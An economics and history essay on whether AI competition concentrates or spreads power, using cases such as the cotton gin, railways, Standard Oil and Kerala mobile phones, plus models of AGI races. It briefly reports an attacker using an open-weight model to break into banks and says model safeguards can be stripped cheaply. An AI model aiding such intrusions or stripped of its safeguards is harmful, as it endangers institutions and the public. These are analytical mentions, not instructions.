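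Downloadable models can spread power as well as lower prices. Alibaba can't switch off the copy of its model that Airbnb has downloaded or raise its price, so Airbnb no longer needs Alibaba's consent to keep using it. An independent developer, a university or a small country could do the same if it had the chips to run the model.

The freedom to use one version of a model doesn't extend to the next. According to the chairs' report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Changing suppliers may also be slow. DoorDash thought it would need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system, although it could drop most of the others more easily.

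The chairs want companies to use American models instead of Chinese ones, so they have reason to stress the dangers. They describe Chinese developers that lose large amounts of money and survive with help from state investment funds and subsidised computing power. If that is right, the low prices are partly the Chinese government's choice, and it could end them. The report also accuses major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models.

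Open-weight models can also harm people who never chose to use them. According to the chairs, an attacker used a DeepSeek model to help break into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. The attacker could download the model without paying for the damage. The report warns that anyone can strip the safeguards from an advanced open-weight model with a few thousand dollars of computing. Such attacks give governments a reason to restrict open-weight models, which would leave buyers with fewer suppliers.

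### Whether leaders stay in the lead

Economists who rely on the idea of creative destruction are less worried about which companies currently lead. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) writes in the survey *AI and the Economy* that "market dominance is rarely permanent" and that new technologies eventually displaced many companies that had once looked unassailable. He offers no data on how long dominance usually lasts. He also describes two effects of AI on competition: the high cost of developing it favours large companies, while cheap access to the finished product helps small ones. He leaves open which effect will be stronger and expects the answer to vary between industries.

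The AI market has had high turnover. Demirer and colleagues report that the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had only 20% of the market four months earlier, and that none of them had existed ten months earlier. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point during the year. The number of developers rose from 43 to 85, but most newcomers made open-weight models, and the number making closed models hardly changed.

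Turnover changes who holds a position, but not necessarily how much power comes with it. American presidents leave office after four or eight years without the presidency becoming any weaker. If three companies take turns leading the AI industry, a decision that needs the leader's agreement still needs only one company's agreement at a time. A leader that expects to be overtaken may treat others better, since its successor could treat it the way it treated them. Or it may use its lead to secure a more lasting advantage, such as a law that makes it harder for newcomers to compete.

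Newcomers can make an industry more competitive and still concentrate power within it. Zeytoon-Nejad cites a *New York Times* report on Medvi, a company that uses AI to help provide healthcare online. It was reportedly on track for about $1.8 billion in annual revenue with a staff of two. He stresses that such companies are exceptional. Medvi is the kind of new competitor to established health companies that creative destruction predicts, but its two staff have far fewer people to persuade than the managers of an established company with similar revenue would.

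### Selling an AI system or keeping it

Lower prices and better products reach the public only if developers sell their best AI, which they usually have good reason to do. A translation model, for example, is as useful to its millionth customer as to its first, and those customers have far more text to translate than the developer ever would.

An AI that predicts share prices is different, because every fund that acts on a prediction moves the price and leaves less profit for the next. Suppose a developer could make £500 million a year by trading on the predictions itself. If it sold them to 100 funds, competition between the funds might cut their combined profit to £100 million, and they wouldn't pay more than that. The developer would make more money by keeping the model to itself. Other tools that work at somebody else's expense, like the one that pushes rivals down a list of search results,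 are also worth most when only one owner has them.

An AI that is good at AI research is a harder case, because a developer can use it and sell it at the same time. Suppose selling it would bring in £2 billion in profit. Serving customers would use chips that could have done £500 million worth of research, and rivals would use the model to improve their own products, which would cost the developer £1 billion. Selling would still leave the developer £500 million better off. But if the model were so useful for research that rivals' progress cost the developer £2 billion, selling would leave it £500 million worse off.

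Now suppose a rival starts selling an equally good model. The first developer can no longer hold anyone back by keeping its own model private, so the £2 billion cost disappears. Even if competition halves the profit from selling to £1 billion, the developer gains £500 million by releasing its model. Close competition therefore encourages developers to sell their models. If one company had a long lead, it would have an incentive to keep its best model to itself, and the public would lose access to the best AI.

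Developers can also sell what the AI produces without selling the AI. Orbital sells software to law firms and now does conveyancing itself. If it kept its best software for its own firm, home buyers might still get a cheaper service, but other law firms would find it harder to compete.

Leading developers have models that the public can't use. METR's study of Anthropic covered some of them, but outsiders have little information about how much better they are than the models on sale. Developers may hold a model back for safety as well as for profit. The House report mentions Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer considered too dangerous for general release. Limiting access may have prevented attacks, but it also meant that only the people allowed to use the model had a powerful tool for finding weaknesses in software.

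That advantage didn't last long. Five months later, according to the same report, an American developer found that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu was comparable at building complete cyberattacks. Holding back a model keeps its abilities scarce only until a competitor releases a similar one, which has so far happened within months.

A company without serious competitors can wait much longer. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) gives the example of AT&T, which had a monopoly on long-distance telephone calls in the United States. AT&T's laboratories invented an answering machine, a speakerphone and a fibre optic cable, but the company kept all three off the market because it feared they would undermine its business. The US government, rather than a competitor, forced AT&T to share its inventions through a 1956 antitrust settlement that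 required it to license more than 7,800 patents free of charge. Corrigan thinks the AI industry is likely to become less competitive, because a few large technology companies control much of the computing power, data and distribution that other developers need.

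## What earlier technologies did to the distribution of power

AT&T's inventions spread because the US government made the company share them. Other technologies have spread power without such an order, and some have concentrated it. In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, George Orwell argued that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones.

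Orwell believed only three or four countries could make an atomic bomb. He expected two or three huge states to divide the world between them, unable to conquer each other but free to threaten everyone else. If the bomb had been as cheap as a bicycle, he thought, it might have caused a return to barbarism, but it might also have ended the centralised police state.

The rule becomes testable if we compare the cost of a tool with the money the weaker side can raise, and check whether that side can get the tool at all. Suppose a rifle costs £500 and a bomber costs £50 million. A rebellious town of 10,000 people who can each contribute £100 has £1 million, which is enough for 2,000 rifles but only a fiftieth of the price of a bomber. A cheap tool that concentrated power, or an expensive one that spread it, would count against the rule.

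The cotton gin, firearms, railways, textile machines and mobile phones help to test the argument from market pressure. For each technology, this section covers who was competing, whom the technology strengthened, how historians or economists measure that effect, and what later changed it.

### The cotton gin

A cotton gin separates cotton fibre from its seeds. Eli Whitney patented his version in 1794, while American planters were competing to supply Britain's new spinning mills. Macmillan's *Technology, Cotton, and Slaves* puts American production at 3,135 bales in 1790 and 731,452 in 1830. The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860, and slaveholders and traders forced around a million of them to move from the older states to new cotton land further south and west.

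The cotton gin saved labour but increased planters' demand for it. Suppose 10 workers need nine days to clean the cotton they pick in one day, so they can pick on only one day in ten. With a gin, they can pick almost every day, and the planter has nearly ten times as much cotton to sell. Each additional worker is then worth far more to the planter.

Historians disagree about how much of slavery's growth to attribute to the gin. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* describes earlier gins that ran on foot, animal, wind or water power. But most planters still used slow, foot-powered gins, even for short-staple cotton, whose fuzzy seeds were hard to remove. Whitney's machine met the need for a faster way to clean short-staple cotton.

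Better seeds mattered too. *Productivity Growth and the Regional Dynamics of Antebellum Southern Development* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2010) finds that American cotton output grew sixtyfold between 1800 and 1860, while output per worker grew fourfold. Planters must therefore have put about 15 times as much labour into cotton. Olmstead and Rhode trace much of the rise in output per worker to seeds that a Mississippi planter named Walter Burling brought back from Mexico City in 1806. Planters crossed them with local cotton to produce plants that were easier to pick.

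In *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy*, Olmstead and Rhode use records from 142 plantations to show that the amount an enslaved worker picked in a day also rose about fourfold. Between 1811 and 1861, daily picking rose from 42 pounds to 126 in the newer cotton states and from 39 to 83 in the older ones. The larger rise in the newer states supports the view that better seeds increased picking rates, because breeders had developed the new varieties for the Mississippi Valley. The historian Edward Baptist argues in *The Half Has Never Been Told* (2014) that overseers raised picking rates through systematic violence. The two explanations are compatible, since better plants increase the maximum a person can pick and violence can force people closer to that maximum.

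Behavioral Scientist's *Slavery and Economic Growth in the Early United States* points out that cotton, unlike sugar, had no technological tie to slave labour. If the United States had abolished slavery in 1790, family farmers might have grown the cotton, as they grew grain in Ohio and Indiana. The cotton gin therefore seems to have removed a limit on slavery's expansion rather than caused that expansion. Planters could not have sold nearly as much cotton without the gin or something like it, but if the people who picked it had been free, they could have kept some of the proceeds or left.

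Orwell's rule fits the cotton gin poorly. The gin was simple enough for local craftsmen to copy, which they did despite Whitney's patent, and small farmers could pay to use a neighbour's. It may well have had an equalising effect among free farmers. But enslaved people could not own a gin or sell what they grew, so its low price did not help them. The profits also brought political power. The Constitution counted three-fifths of the enslaved population in allotting seats in the House of Representatives, so slaveholders' states gained seats for people who could not vote.

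The Civil War and the Thirteenth Amendment ended slavery in 1865. The South kept using the cotton gin, and by 1880 it was growing more cotton than before the war. Many freed people became sharecroppers in debt to landowners, and southern states later took the vote away from most Black men. Still, sharecroppers could move to another farm at the end of the year, and planters could no longer sell sharecroppers' children.

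### From siege guns to mass armies

Gunpowder at first strengthened kings. A noble with a good castle could defy a king for months, but by the middle of the fifteenth century heavy guns could break down the walls much sooner, and few nobles could afford enough of them to do the same to the king. Engineers answered with low, thick fortifications that withstood cannon better. These were also very expensive, so they mostly protected rich rulers and cities.

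Muskets used the same gunpowder but had nearly the opposite effect. Orwell thought the flintlock musket made the American and French revolutions possible because it worked fairly well and could be made almost anywhere. The later breech-loading rifle was more complicated, but scores of countries could produce it and it was easy to smuggle. He wrote that rifles let Boers, Bulgarians, Ethiopians and Moroccans fight for their independence, sometimes successfully. He thought every military development after that had favoured the state over the individual. By his count, five countries could wage war on a grand scale in 1939, and only three could in 1945.

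Orwell picked his examples from memory, whereas Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected figures on the armies of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000 to explain why governments began to raise armies of millions and later stopped. Their measure also bears on power, because a ruler who needs a tenth of the population as soldiers needs the cooperation of many more people than one who needs a hundredth.

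Before railways, soldiers could walk to a battlefield but could not carry enough food. Wagons brought some supplies, and the army took the rest from the land it crossed. An army of millions would soon have starved. Trains could carry enough food for an army that size, and the telegraph let generals command it. Many scholars had instead attributed the rise of mass armies to the French Revolution, which spread the idea that every citizen should fight for the nation.

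To test these explanations, Onorato and his co-authors checked whether armies grew or shrank after three dates: 1789, the year of the French Revolution; 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war; and 1970, around the time cruise missiles were becoming practical. The researchers found no clear rise in army size across the great powers after 1789. Armies became much larger after 1859 and smaller after 1970, in absolute numbers and as a share of the population.

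Onorato and colleagues then compared countries. Those with more kilometres of railway mobilised more of their people, and those with cruise missiles mobilised fewer, even after allowing for population, income and type of government. Governments that wanted large armies might have built more railways, which would exaggerate the effect. But earlier research by Dan Bogart suggests that governments expecting a war mostly took over railways or influenced their routes rather than building more track. Onorato and colleagues have no such check for cruise missiles, so their argument about missiles is weaker. Railways also had a larger effect in countries where more people could read, which the researchers use as a rough sign of national feeling. People's willingness to fight therefore seems to have helped governments raise the mass armies that railways made possible.

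Railways are a second difficulty for Orwell's rule, because they were among the most expensive things anyone had ever built, yet they made rulers depend more on ordinary people. Other scholars have linked mass warfare to higher taxes on the rich and to the growth of the welfare state. Britain gave the vote to almost all men, and to many women over 30, in 1918, after millions of men without a vote had served in the First World War.

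Soldiers did not always gain influence when governments depended on them. The Soviet Union raised one of the largest armies in history without allowing its soldiers a free election. Conscripts can bargain with a government only if they can organise, and a secret police force makes that very dangerous. Guided weapons have since reduced the number of people a government needs to persuade or coerce. A missile crew of a few dozen can destroy a target that might once have required a division.

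### Railways and Standard Oil

Railways also let a company make ploughs or sewing machines in one region of the United States and sell them in another, and the larger scale lowered its costs, according to Harvard Magazine's *Railroads' impact in the U.S.A* (2013). This could concentrate an industry and give customers more choice at the same time. Suppose 100 towns each have one plough-maker. A railway connects them, and eventually only five large makers remain, each selling in every town. A farmer can now choose from five makers instead of one, but the country has 95 fewer independent firms.

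John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded Standard Oil in Ohio in 1870, when it had roughly a tenth of American oil refining. By about 1880 it had roughly nine-tenths. Refiners competed to sell kerosene for lamps, and railways competed to carry it. A railway has to pay for its track whether or not trains run, so it will offer a good price to a customer who can fill a train every day, as Standard could and most of its rivals couldn't.

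Suppose every refiner earns 20 cents a barrel after paying for transport. A railway then secretly gives the largest one a rebate of 30 cents a barrel. That refiner can cut its price by 25 cents and still earn 25 cents a barrel, while a rival that matches the price loses 5 cents a barrel, even if it refines oil just as well.

In 1872 several railways agreed to a scheme called the South Improvement Company, whose members would receive rebates on their own oil and payments on the oil their rivals shipped. Public anger ended the scheme before it took effect, but within about six weeks Standard Oil had bought 22 of its 26 competitors in Cleveland. It bought more refineries after the financial panic of 1873, much as Wheeler fears that dominant AI firms would absorb their rivals after a crash.

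Economists still disagree about why Standard Oil came to dominate refining. *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"* (Granitz and Klein, 1996) suggests that the railways wanted to stop undercutting each other and needed someone to enforce their agreement. In this account, Standard could punish a railway that took more than its share of the traffic by shipping oil with another, and the railways gave Standard better terms than its rivals in return. Other economists give more credit to Standard's efficient refineries and careful management. Kerosene became much cheaper during Standard's rise, so customers gained, as defenders of markets would expect. But independent refiners had little choice except to sell their businesses or accept Standard's terms.

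Congress responded with two laws. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required railways to publish their rates and banned secret rebates, although enforcement was weak until Congress strengthened the rules in 1903. The Sherman Act of 1890 banned agreements that restrained trade and attempts to monopolise it. In 1911 the Supreme Court used the Sherman Act to break Standard Oil into 34 companies.

Competition had already begun to weaken Standard Oil before the break-up. New oilfields in Texas and elsewhere had brought in rivals, and the company's share of refining had fallen to around two-thirds. The break-up did little to reduce Rockefeller's wealth, because shareholders received shares in all the new companies and many of those shares rose in value. It dispersed power gradually. The same people owned the 34 companies at first, but each company had its own managers, and several became competitors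 over the following decades.

### Spinning machines and power looms

Textile machines helped British weavers, a large group of workers, for about 20 years before their wages collapsed. Spinners turned raw cotton into yarn, and weavers turned yarn into cloth. According to MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026), weavers gained when machines made yarn cheaper and lost when factories began to weave by machine.

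*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes how cheaper spinning benefited handloom weavers. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours in the early eighteenth century and 300 by about 1795. People still wove the cheap yarn at home on handlooms, so weavers were in great demand. Between 1780 and 1800, by some accounts, they worked four days a week and earned 40 shillings. They chose their own hours, and many sold cloth rather than their labour.

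Access to the spinning machines was already unequal. The jenny was small enough for a cottage, while larger machines needed a factory. In 1780 cotton spinners complained to Parliament that the patented machines mostly belonged to the rich, while "the Jennyes are in the Hands of the Poor".

A handloom weaver's weekly wage fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while a factory worker's barely changed, going from 121 pence to 124. Acemoglu and Johnson connect the fall to the power loom, but their own figures suggest it wasn't the main cause at first. In 1813 Britain had only about 2,400 power looms, compared with 212,000 handloom weavers, yet average pay across the cotton industry fell by a quarter between 1806 and 1815. Weaving was easy to learn, and tens of thousands of people had joined the trade, which probably pushed pay down. War also disrupted Britain's exports. The power loom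 better explains why wages didn't recover. By the mid-1820s a boy minding two power looms could do up to 15 times as much as a weaver at home, and by 1833 there were at least 100,000 of the machines.

Workers lost control over their time as well as income. Factory owners set the hours, and in some areas they agreed not to hire anyone who had left another local employer. Workers had no legal right to bargain together, and fewer than 10% of men could vote before 1832. When perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester in 1819 to demand political reform, troops broke up the meeting by force.

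The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably influenced him.

Whether workers in the whole country had a similar experience is much less certain. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, compared output per worker with wages after allowing for the cost of living:

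| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

In "Engels' Pause", Allen estimates that the share of British national income going to profits doubled, from about 20% in the late eighteenth century to over 40% by the middle of the nineteenth. The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of factory towns in 1845, just as wages were beginning to catch up.

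*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) disputes the size of this gap. Crafts calculates that Allen's own methods should give growth of 39% for output and 18% for wages between 1780 and 1840, which cuts the difference from 34 percentage points to 21. He also points out that a real wage can be measured against the price of what workers buy or the price of what they make. Suppose a mill worker earns 10 shillings a week while the price of cloth halves and the price of bread stays the same. The worker can buy no more bread, but the mill owner must sell twice as much cloth to pay the wage. The price of bread is the better guide to how well the worker lives, and the price of cloth to how the worker and the owner divide what they produce.

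When Crafts uses the prices of everything Britain produced, labour's share of national income rises slightly, from about 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860. Profits still grew a great deal, but mostly at the expense of landowners. If he is right, the machines shifted economic power from one part of the elite to another, and factory owners later gained a political voice that landowners had kept largely to themselves. But labour's share of income doesn't show who sets workers' hours or whether they can safely complain, so Crafts's figures don't cast doubt on the weavers' loss of independence.

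Explanations for the later improvement also differ. In Allen's model, owners saved and invested much of their profit, and wages rose once there was enough capital for the new technology. Acemoglu and Johnson stress that later machines created new jobs in design, repair and clerical work, and that workers gained votes and unions. Allen's explanation gives more reason to expect wages to rise without legislation. But it depends on people working with the machines, so that more machines make each worker more productive. Investment in AI that did the whole job would not necessarily raise wages.

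### Mobile phones in Kerala

On the morning of 14 January 1997, 11 fishermen in Badagara, on the coast of Kerala, India, found no buyers and threw their sardines into the sea. Another 27 buyers within 15 kilometres were about to go home without fish. *The Digital Provide* (Jensen 2007) uses this example to show how a lack of information hurt both sides. Fishermen couldn't find out prices while at sea, and they had time to visit only one market before the markets closed.

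Mobile phone coverage reached three parts of the coast at different times between 1997 and 2001, so Jensen could compare places that had it with places that did not yet. Fishermen began calling buyers from their boats. The Oxford Internet Institute says that almost no boats sold outside their home market in 1996, but perhaps a third did on any given day by 2001. Price variation between markets fell from a typical 60% to 70% of the average to 15% or less. Fishermen had been wasting 5% to 8% of their catch, and this stopped completely. Their profits rose by 8% on average, while consumers paid 4% less.

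Boats without phones gained too, because boats with phones went elsewhere when the local market was full. Their profits rose by 97 rupees a day, compared with 184 for boats with phones. Phone users tended to have larger boats, so the absolute gap in profits between large and small boats probably widened even though everyone was better off. Jensen found no sign that this let large boats dominate the markets. With many small buyers and sellers, nobody could control the price.

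Srinivasan and Burrell (2015), in *On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists*, returned to northern Kerala in 2012 and interviewed 80 people in the fish trade. They accept Jensen's main result but explain why phones were so useful there. Fishers had once depended on a single buyer. Societies run by the government and by fishers had since invested in equipment and organised auctions, which left fishers free to sell at different markets. A fisher who has to sell to a buyer because he owes that buyer money gains little from learning that the next village pays twice as much.

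By 2012 only some people in Kerala's fish trade relied on phones for prices. Many valued them more for maintaining relationships with other traders or calling for help in an emergency. Srinivasan and Burrell worry that aid agencies began sending out price information in places where sellers lacked the freedom Kerala's fishers had. Kerala fits Orwell's rule, since phones were cheap and both sides gained, but the phones added to power that fishers had already won by organising.

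### What separates the cases

Cost explains some of the differences between these technologies, but three other features matter at least as much: whether the technology depended on many people's willing cooperation, who could own it, and what laws applied to it.

| Technology | Cost of entry | Need for willing people | Who could own it | What the law did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton gin | Low | Many workers, whom owners could force | Free farmers and planters | Protected slavery until 1865 |
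| Siege guns | High | Small crews | Rulers and rich cities | Mostly followed the rulers |
| Muskets and rifles | Low | One for each gun | Almost anyone who could get one | Varied by country |
| Railways in war | High | Millions of soldiers | States and companies | Allowed conscription |
| Railways in the oil trade | High | Little need for rival refiners' consent | A few companies | Banned secret rebates, then broke up Standard |
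| Power looms | High | Fewer and less skilled workers | Factory owners | Restricted unions and the vote |
| Mobile phones | Low | Buyers and sellers free to refuse | Most boat owners | Supported fishers' societies |

Orwell's rule often works for weapons partly because weapons have needed people to use them. Suppose a landlord has £50,000 and 50 loyal guards, and faces 1,000 villagers with £10 each. Rifles cost £10. The landlord can afford 5,000 but has only 50 people to fire them, so the villagers can use 20 times as many. If guns could aim and fire themselves and still cost £10, the landlord could use all 5,000 against the villagers' 1,000. The advantage would shift from the side with more people to the side with more money, even though the price of a gun hadn't changed.

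AI agents resemble guns that fire themselves. A cheap agent helps a tenant, but a property company can run 10,000 copies without hiring a supervisor for each. A fall in the price of AI is therefore weaker evidence that power is spreading more evenly than a fall in the price of rifles or phones would be. Myerson's contrast between motors, which replaced muscle, and electric circuits, which made office workers more useful, also depends on whether the technology needs people to operate it. The comparison with rifles remains useful where AI still needs a person in the room, as in nursing, or where a user gains nothing from a second copy, as with a translation.

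A frontier AI model is very expensive to train, as a battleship was to build, but cheap to use, like a musket. No earlier technology in the table combined a high initial cost with cheap use to the same degree. A second battleship cost nearly as much as the first, whereas a second copy of a model costs almost nothing to make. But running many copies takes chips, so those who already have the computers to run a copied model gain most of the power from it.

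How much a user depends on the supplier differs between kinds of AI. A downloaded open-weight model keeps working if its user falls out with the developer, just as a musket kept working after its owner quarrelled with the gunsmith. Businesses that subscribe to another company's AI are more like the small refiners who shipped their oil by rail. A cloud company could give its largest customer cheaper computing power and charge that customer's rivals more. A rule like the one in the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which required published prices and banned secret rebates, would address this even if the cloud company stayed just as large.

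AI differs from the cotton gin in that most of the people it might weaken already have legal rights and a vote. But it is worryingly similar to guided weapons, which let governments do without many of the people they had once needed. The laws on slavery and factory work changed while employers still needed those workers, so neither case shows how well rights last after that need ends.

### The trouble with chosen cases

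A writer can make history seem to show that technology concentrates power, or that it spreads it, by choosing which technologies to include. Suppose 100 technologies affected the distribution of power, and 20 of them concentrated it. A writer who picks eight of those 20 and two of the other 80 will find concentration in 80% of the cases, although it happened in only 20%. The five cases here have the same problem. Historians have studied the cotton gin and Standard Oil so closely partly because their consequences were so large, while far fewer people have written about the political effects of technologies such as the zip or the tin opener.

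Milner and Solstad's study of 20 technologies comes closer to a fair sample, but it too covers inventions that spread widely enough for governments to count them. Great powers are also an unusual group, since a state that kept losing wars would have stopped being one. Onorato and his colleagues found that their result for railways also held in a wider set of countries.

A single historical case can refute a rule that is supposed to have no exceptions. The cotton gin refutes the claim that a cheap technology always helps the weak, and the mass army refutes the claim that an expensive one never does. Orwell expected exceptions and said only that his rule was generally true. Cases can also show how something works, as Standard Oil's rebates do, but they can't show how likely AI is to follow the same course.

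These cases also leave plenty of room for argument about whether the technology was responsible. *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith 1994), a collection of 13 essays, comes from a tradition in which historians mostly regard technologies as products of society that democracies can control. The cotton gin and the Kerala phones support that view, since their effects depended on existing laws and institutions. Railways in war fit better with Dafoe's idea that military competition narrows people's choices over time, because great powers with very different governments all ended up with mass armies.

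Historians can reach opposite conclusions about whether a technology concentrated power, depending on the date at which they stop. Gunpowder strengthened kings in 1450 but rebels in 1780. Orwell noted that people had expected radio to bring nations together, but that governments had used it to keep them apart. Schneier argues in *The Quick vs. the Strong* that such reversals follow a pattern. Dissidents, criminals and other outsiders adopt a new technology first because they are nimble. Large institutions adopt it later but have more power for it to magnify. Suppose a group of dissidents has 1 unit of power and a government has 100, and the internet doubles both. At first the dissidents have 2 units against 100, and the technology appears to favor them. Once the government catches up, they have 2 against 200.

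Schneier wrote this in 2017, when he thought the strong were winning but newer technologies could shift the balance of power back within 20 years. The sequence fits the early internet better than it fits AI. The largest technology companies had the best models almost from the beginning, and governments and banks have not been far behind hackers in using them.

The weavers are the clearest example of how early evidence about a technology's effects can mislead. In 1795, after mechanical spinning had been spreading for more than 20 years, an economist visiting Lancashire would have found good wage figures showing that machines had made weavers prosperous. ChatGPT is only four years old, so current evidence about AI's effects could mislead in the same way.

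## Whether market pressure is the cause

Even if better evidence eventually shows that AI has concentrated power, it may not show why. Saying that market pressure is the cause implies that weaker competitive pressure would have led to less concentration with the same technology.

A fair test of whether market pressure concentrates power would reduce what each AI company gains from being ahead, while keeping the number of companies the same. If three companies merged into one, they would stop competing, but the merger itself would concentrate power. Suppose customers in each of two countries spend a total of £30 billion a year on the same kinds of AI. In one country, the company with the best model gets all the money. In the other, every company with a good enough model gets £10 billion. If a single company came to dominate in each country, perhaps because each government had picked a favourite,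 market pressure could not be the main cause of the concentration.

Nobody can run an experiment to test whether market pressure is the cause. But power can become concentrated without it, since the Soviet government abolished most private business and still concentrated power to an extreme degree. Market pressure could still be an important cause where companies compete.

### Too much competition or too little

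Hendrycks and others who study AI races think there is too much competition. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) describes the race as a failure of coordination. Each developer does better by speeding up, whatever the others do. They would all be better off if everyone held back, but nobody can enforce an agreement to do so. Dasdan expects AI to be harder to control than nuclear weapons, partly because the same systems have civilian and military uses and outsiders can't verify what developers are doing.

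This reasoning applies better to accidents than to concentration of power. Every developer loses if a race ends in catastrophe, so they all have a reason to accept limits. But a developer that ends up dominant has gained from the race, so a company that expects to win may want to keep racing even if it could trust its rivals to stop.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, thinks there is too little competition. Its report *Artificial Power* (2025) argues that Google, Meta and Microsoft gathered so much data, computing power and money that they could outspend challengers or buy them. In 2023 several new developers seemed ready to disrupt the market. Two years later, the main companies were Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI (backed by Microsoft) and Anthropic (backed by Amazon and Google).

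Later events have weakened some of AI Now's argument. AI Now wrote that no profitable uses of AI existed or were on the horizon, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic has since made a profit in two consecutive quarters. Anthropic and OpenAI also have better public models than most of the tech giants that were expected to hold them back. AI Now's point about dependence is stronger, as Microsoft's leverage over OpenAI showed.

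More competition doesn't always make companies release AI sooner. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that it can push a release too early or too late. If being first brings a large advantage, companies may release AI before it is safe. But a company may also wait for a rival to take the risk of going first, so that everyone else can learn from what goes wrong.

### The Chicago study of the race to AGI

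*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) formally models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. It assumes that being first is worth an enormous amount and that unsafe AGI could be a catastrophe for everyone. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

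When the same total resources are divided among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. If there are enough firms, they keep racing even though each expects to lose from it.

Suppose ten firms race for a prize worth £50 billion, and the risk of catastrophe costs each of them £10 billion on average. A one-in-ten chance of the prize is worth £5 billion, so every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out alone gives up its £5 billion chance and still faces the £10 billion risk from the other nine. With only four firms, each firm's chance would be worth £12.5 billion, which is more than the risk costs it.

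Raising the cost of a catastrophe to £100 billion wouldn't persuade any of the ten to drop out, because they would face that cost either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion with a different model, in which the size of a shared catastrophe doesn't affect when the players deploy their AI. Both results weaken if one firm's caution makes a catastrophe noticeably less likely.

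Limiting firms' resources doesn't always improve safety. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that when there are few firms, extra resources can also make the race safer, because firms can spend more on both speed and safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

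The study is about safety, and it doesn't show that competition concentrates power. It assumes that the winner gets a huge reward, which the argument about power has to establish. It also finds that mergers can improve safety in some circumstances, but mergers leave fewer firms whose cooperation anyone needs. Its results therefore don't settle whether fewer or more developers would be better for someone worried about both accidents and concentration.

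### Competing for customers and competing for dominance

The two diagnoses conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different kinds of competition. Competition for customers limits each seller's power, since a seller that charges too much or imposes bad terms loses business. A contest for a dominant position rewards whatever tactics win it, and the winner then has less need to please customers.

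The same company can both compete for customers and race to dominate its industry. Suppose it has £1 billion to invest. Improving its service would bring in £1.2 billion from customers, while spending the money on the race would raise its chance of dominance by 10 percentage points. If dominance is worth £20 billion, the race has an expected return of £2 billion, so the company invests in that instead of its service. If the company expects a competition authority to regulate or break up any dominant firm, dominance might be worth only £8 billion. The expected return from the race then falls to £800 million, and improving the service is the better investment.

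*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a model for comparing such changes. It applies Hirshleifer's gap formula to the dates on which companies finish instead of to their resources. In the model, a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. The race runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies take 18 months to cover this period, but would take 69 under a common rule that served their joint interests.

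| Companies and rules | Computing power spent on making AI more capable | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies race | 11% | 53% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 75% |
| Four companies race | 95% | 81% |
| Three race, but the winner's prize falls from half of the industry's value to a quarter | 8% | 49% |
| Three compete, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 12% |
| Three follow a common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

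Antitrust policy could therefore make the race more or less dangerous. Splitting one of two companies to create a third would raise the risk from 53% to 75%. With three companies, halving the winner's share of the industry's value would lower the risk from 75% to 49%. A rule that made it easy for customers to leave a dominant company might reduce the winner's share without adding a competitor.

The 75% is an illustrative figure from the AI Futures Project. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the model's companies would spend half their computing power on research, and didn't measure how strongly real companies respond to the prize. The table is therefore better evidence for the direction of each change than for its size.

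In this model, slowing all the companies down equally makes a catastrophe much less likely but doesn't make a dominant company any less likely. One company wins the prize whether they race or follow a common rule, and if there are three equal companies, each has a one-in-three chance either way.

### Other causes of concentration

Rivalry between states puts pressure on governments even where no market exists. If all American AI companies merged, the United States would still have a reason to race China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival state. Dasdan points to the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on governing such weapons. Like Milner and Solstad's data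 on earlier technologies, the drones are evidence that rivalry spreads technology, not that it concentrates power. But Forethought estimates that heads of government play a larger part than company leaders in the most likely routes to extreme concentration.

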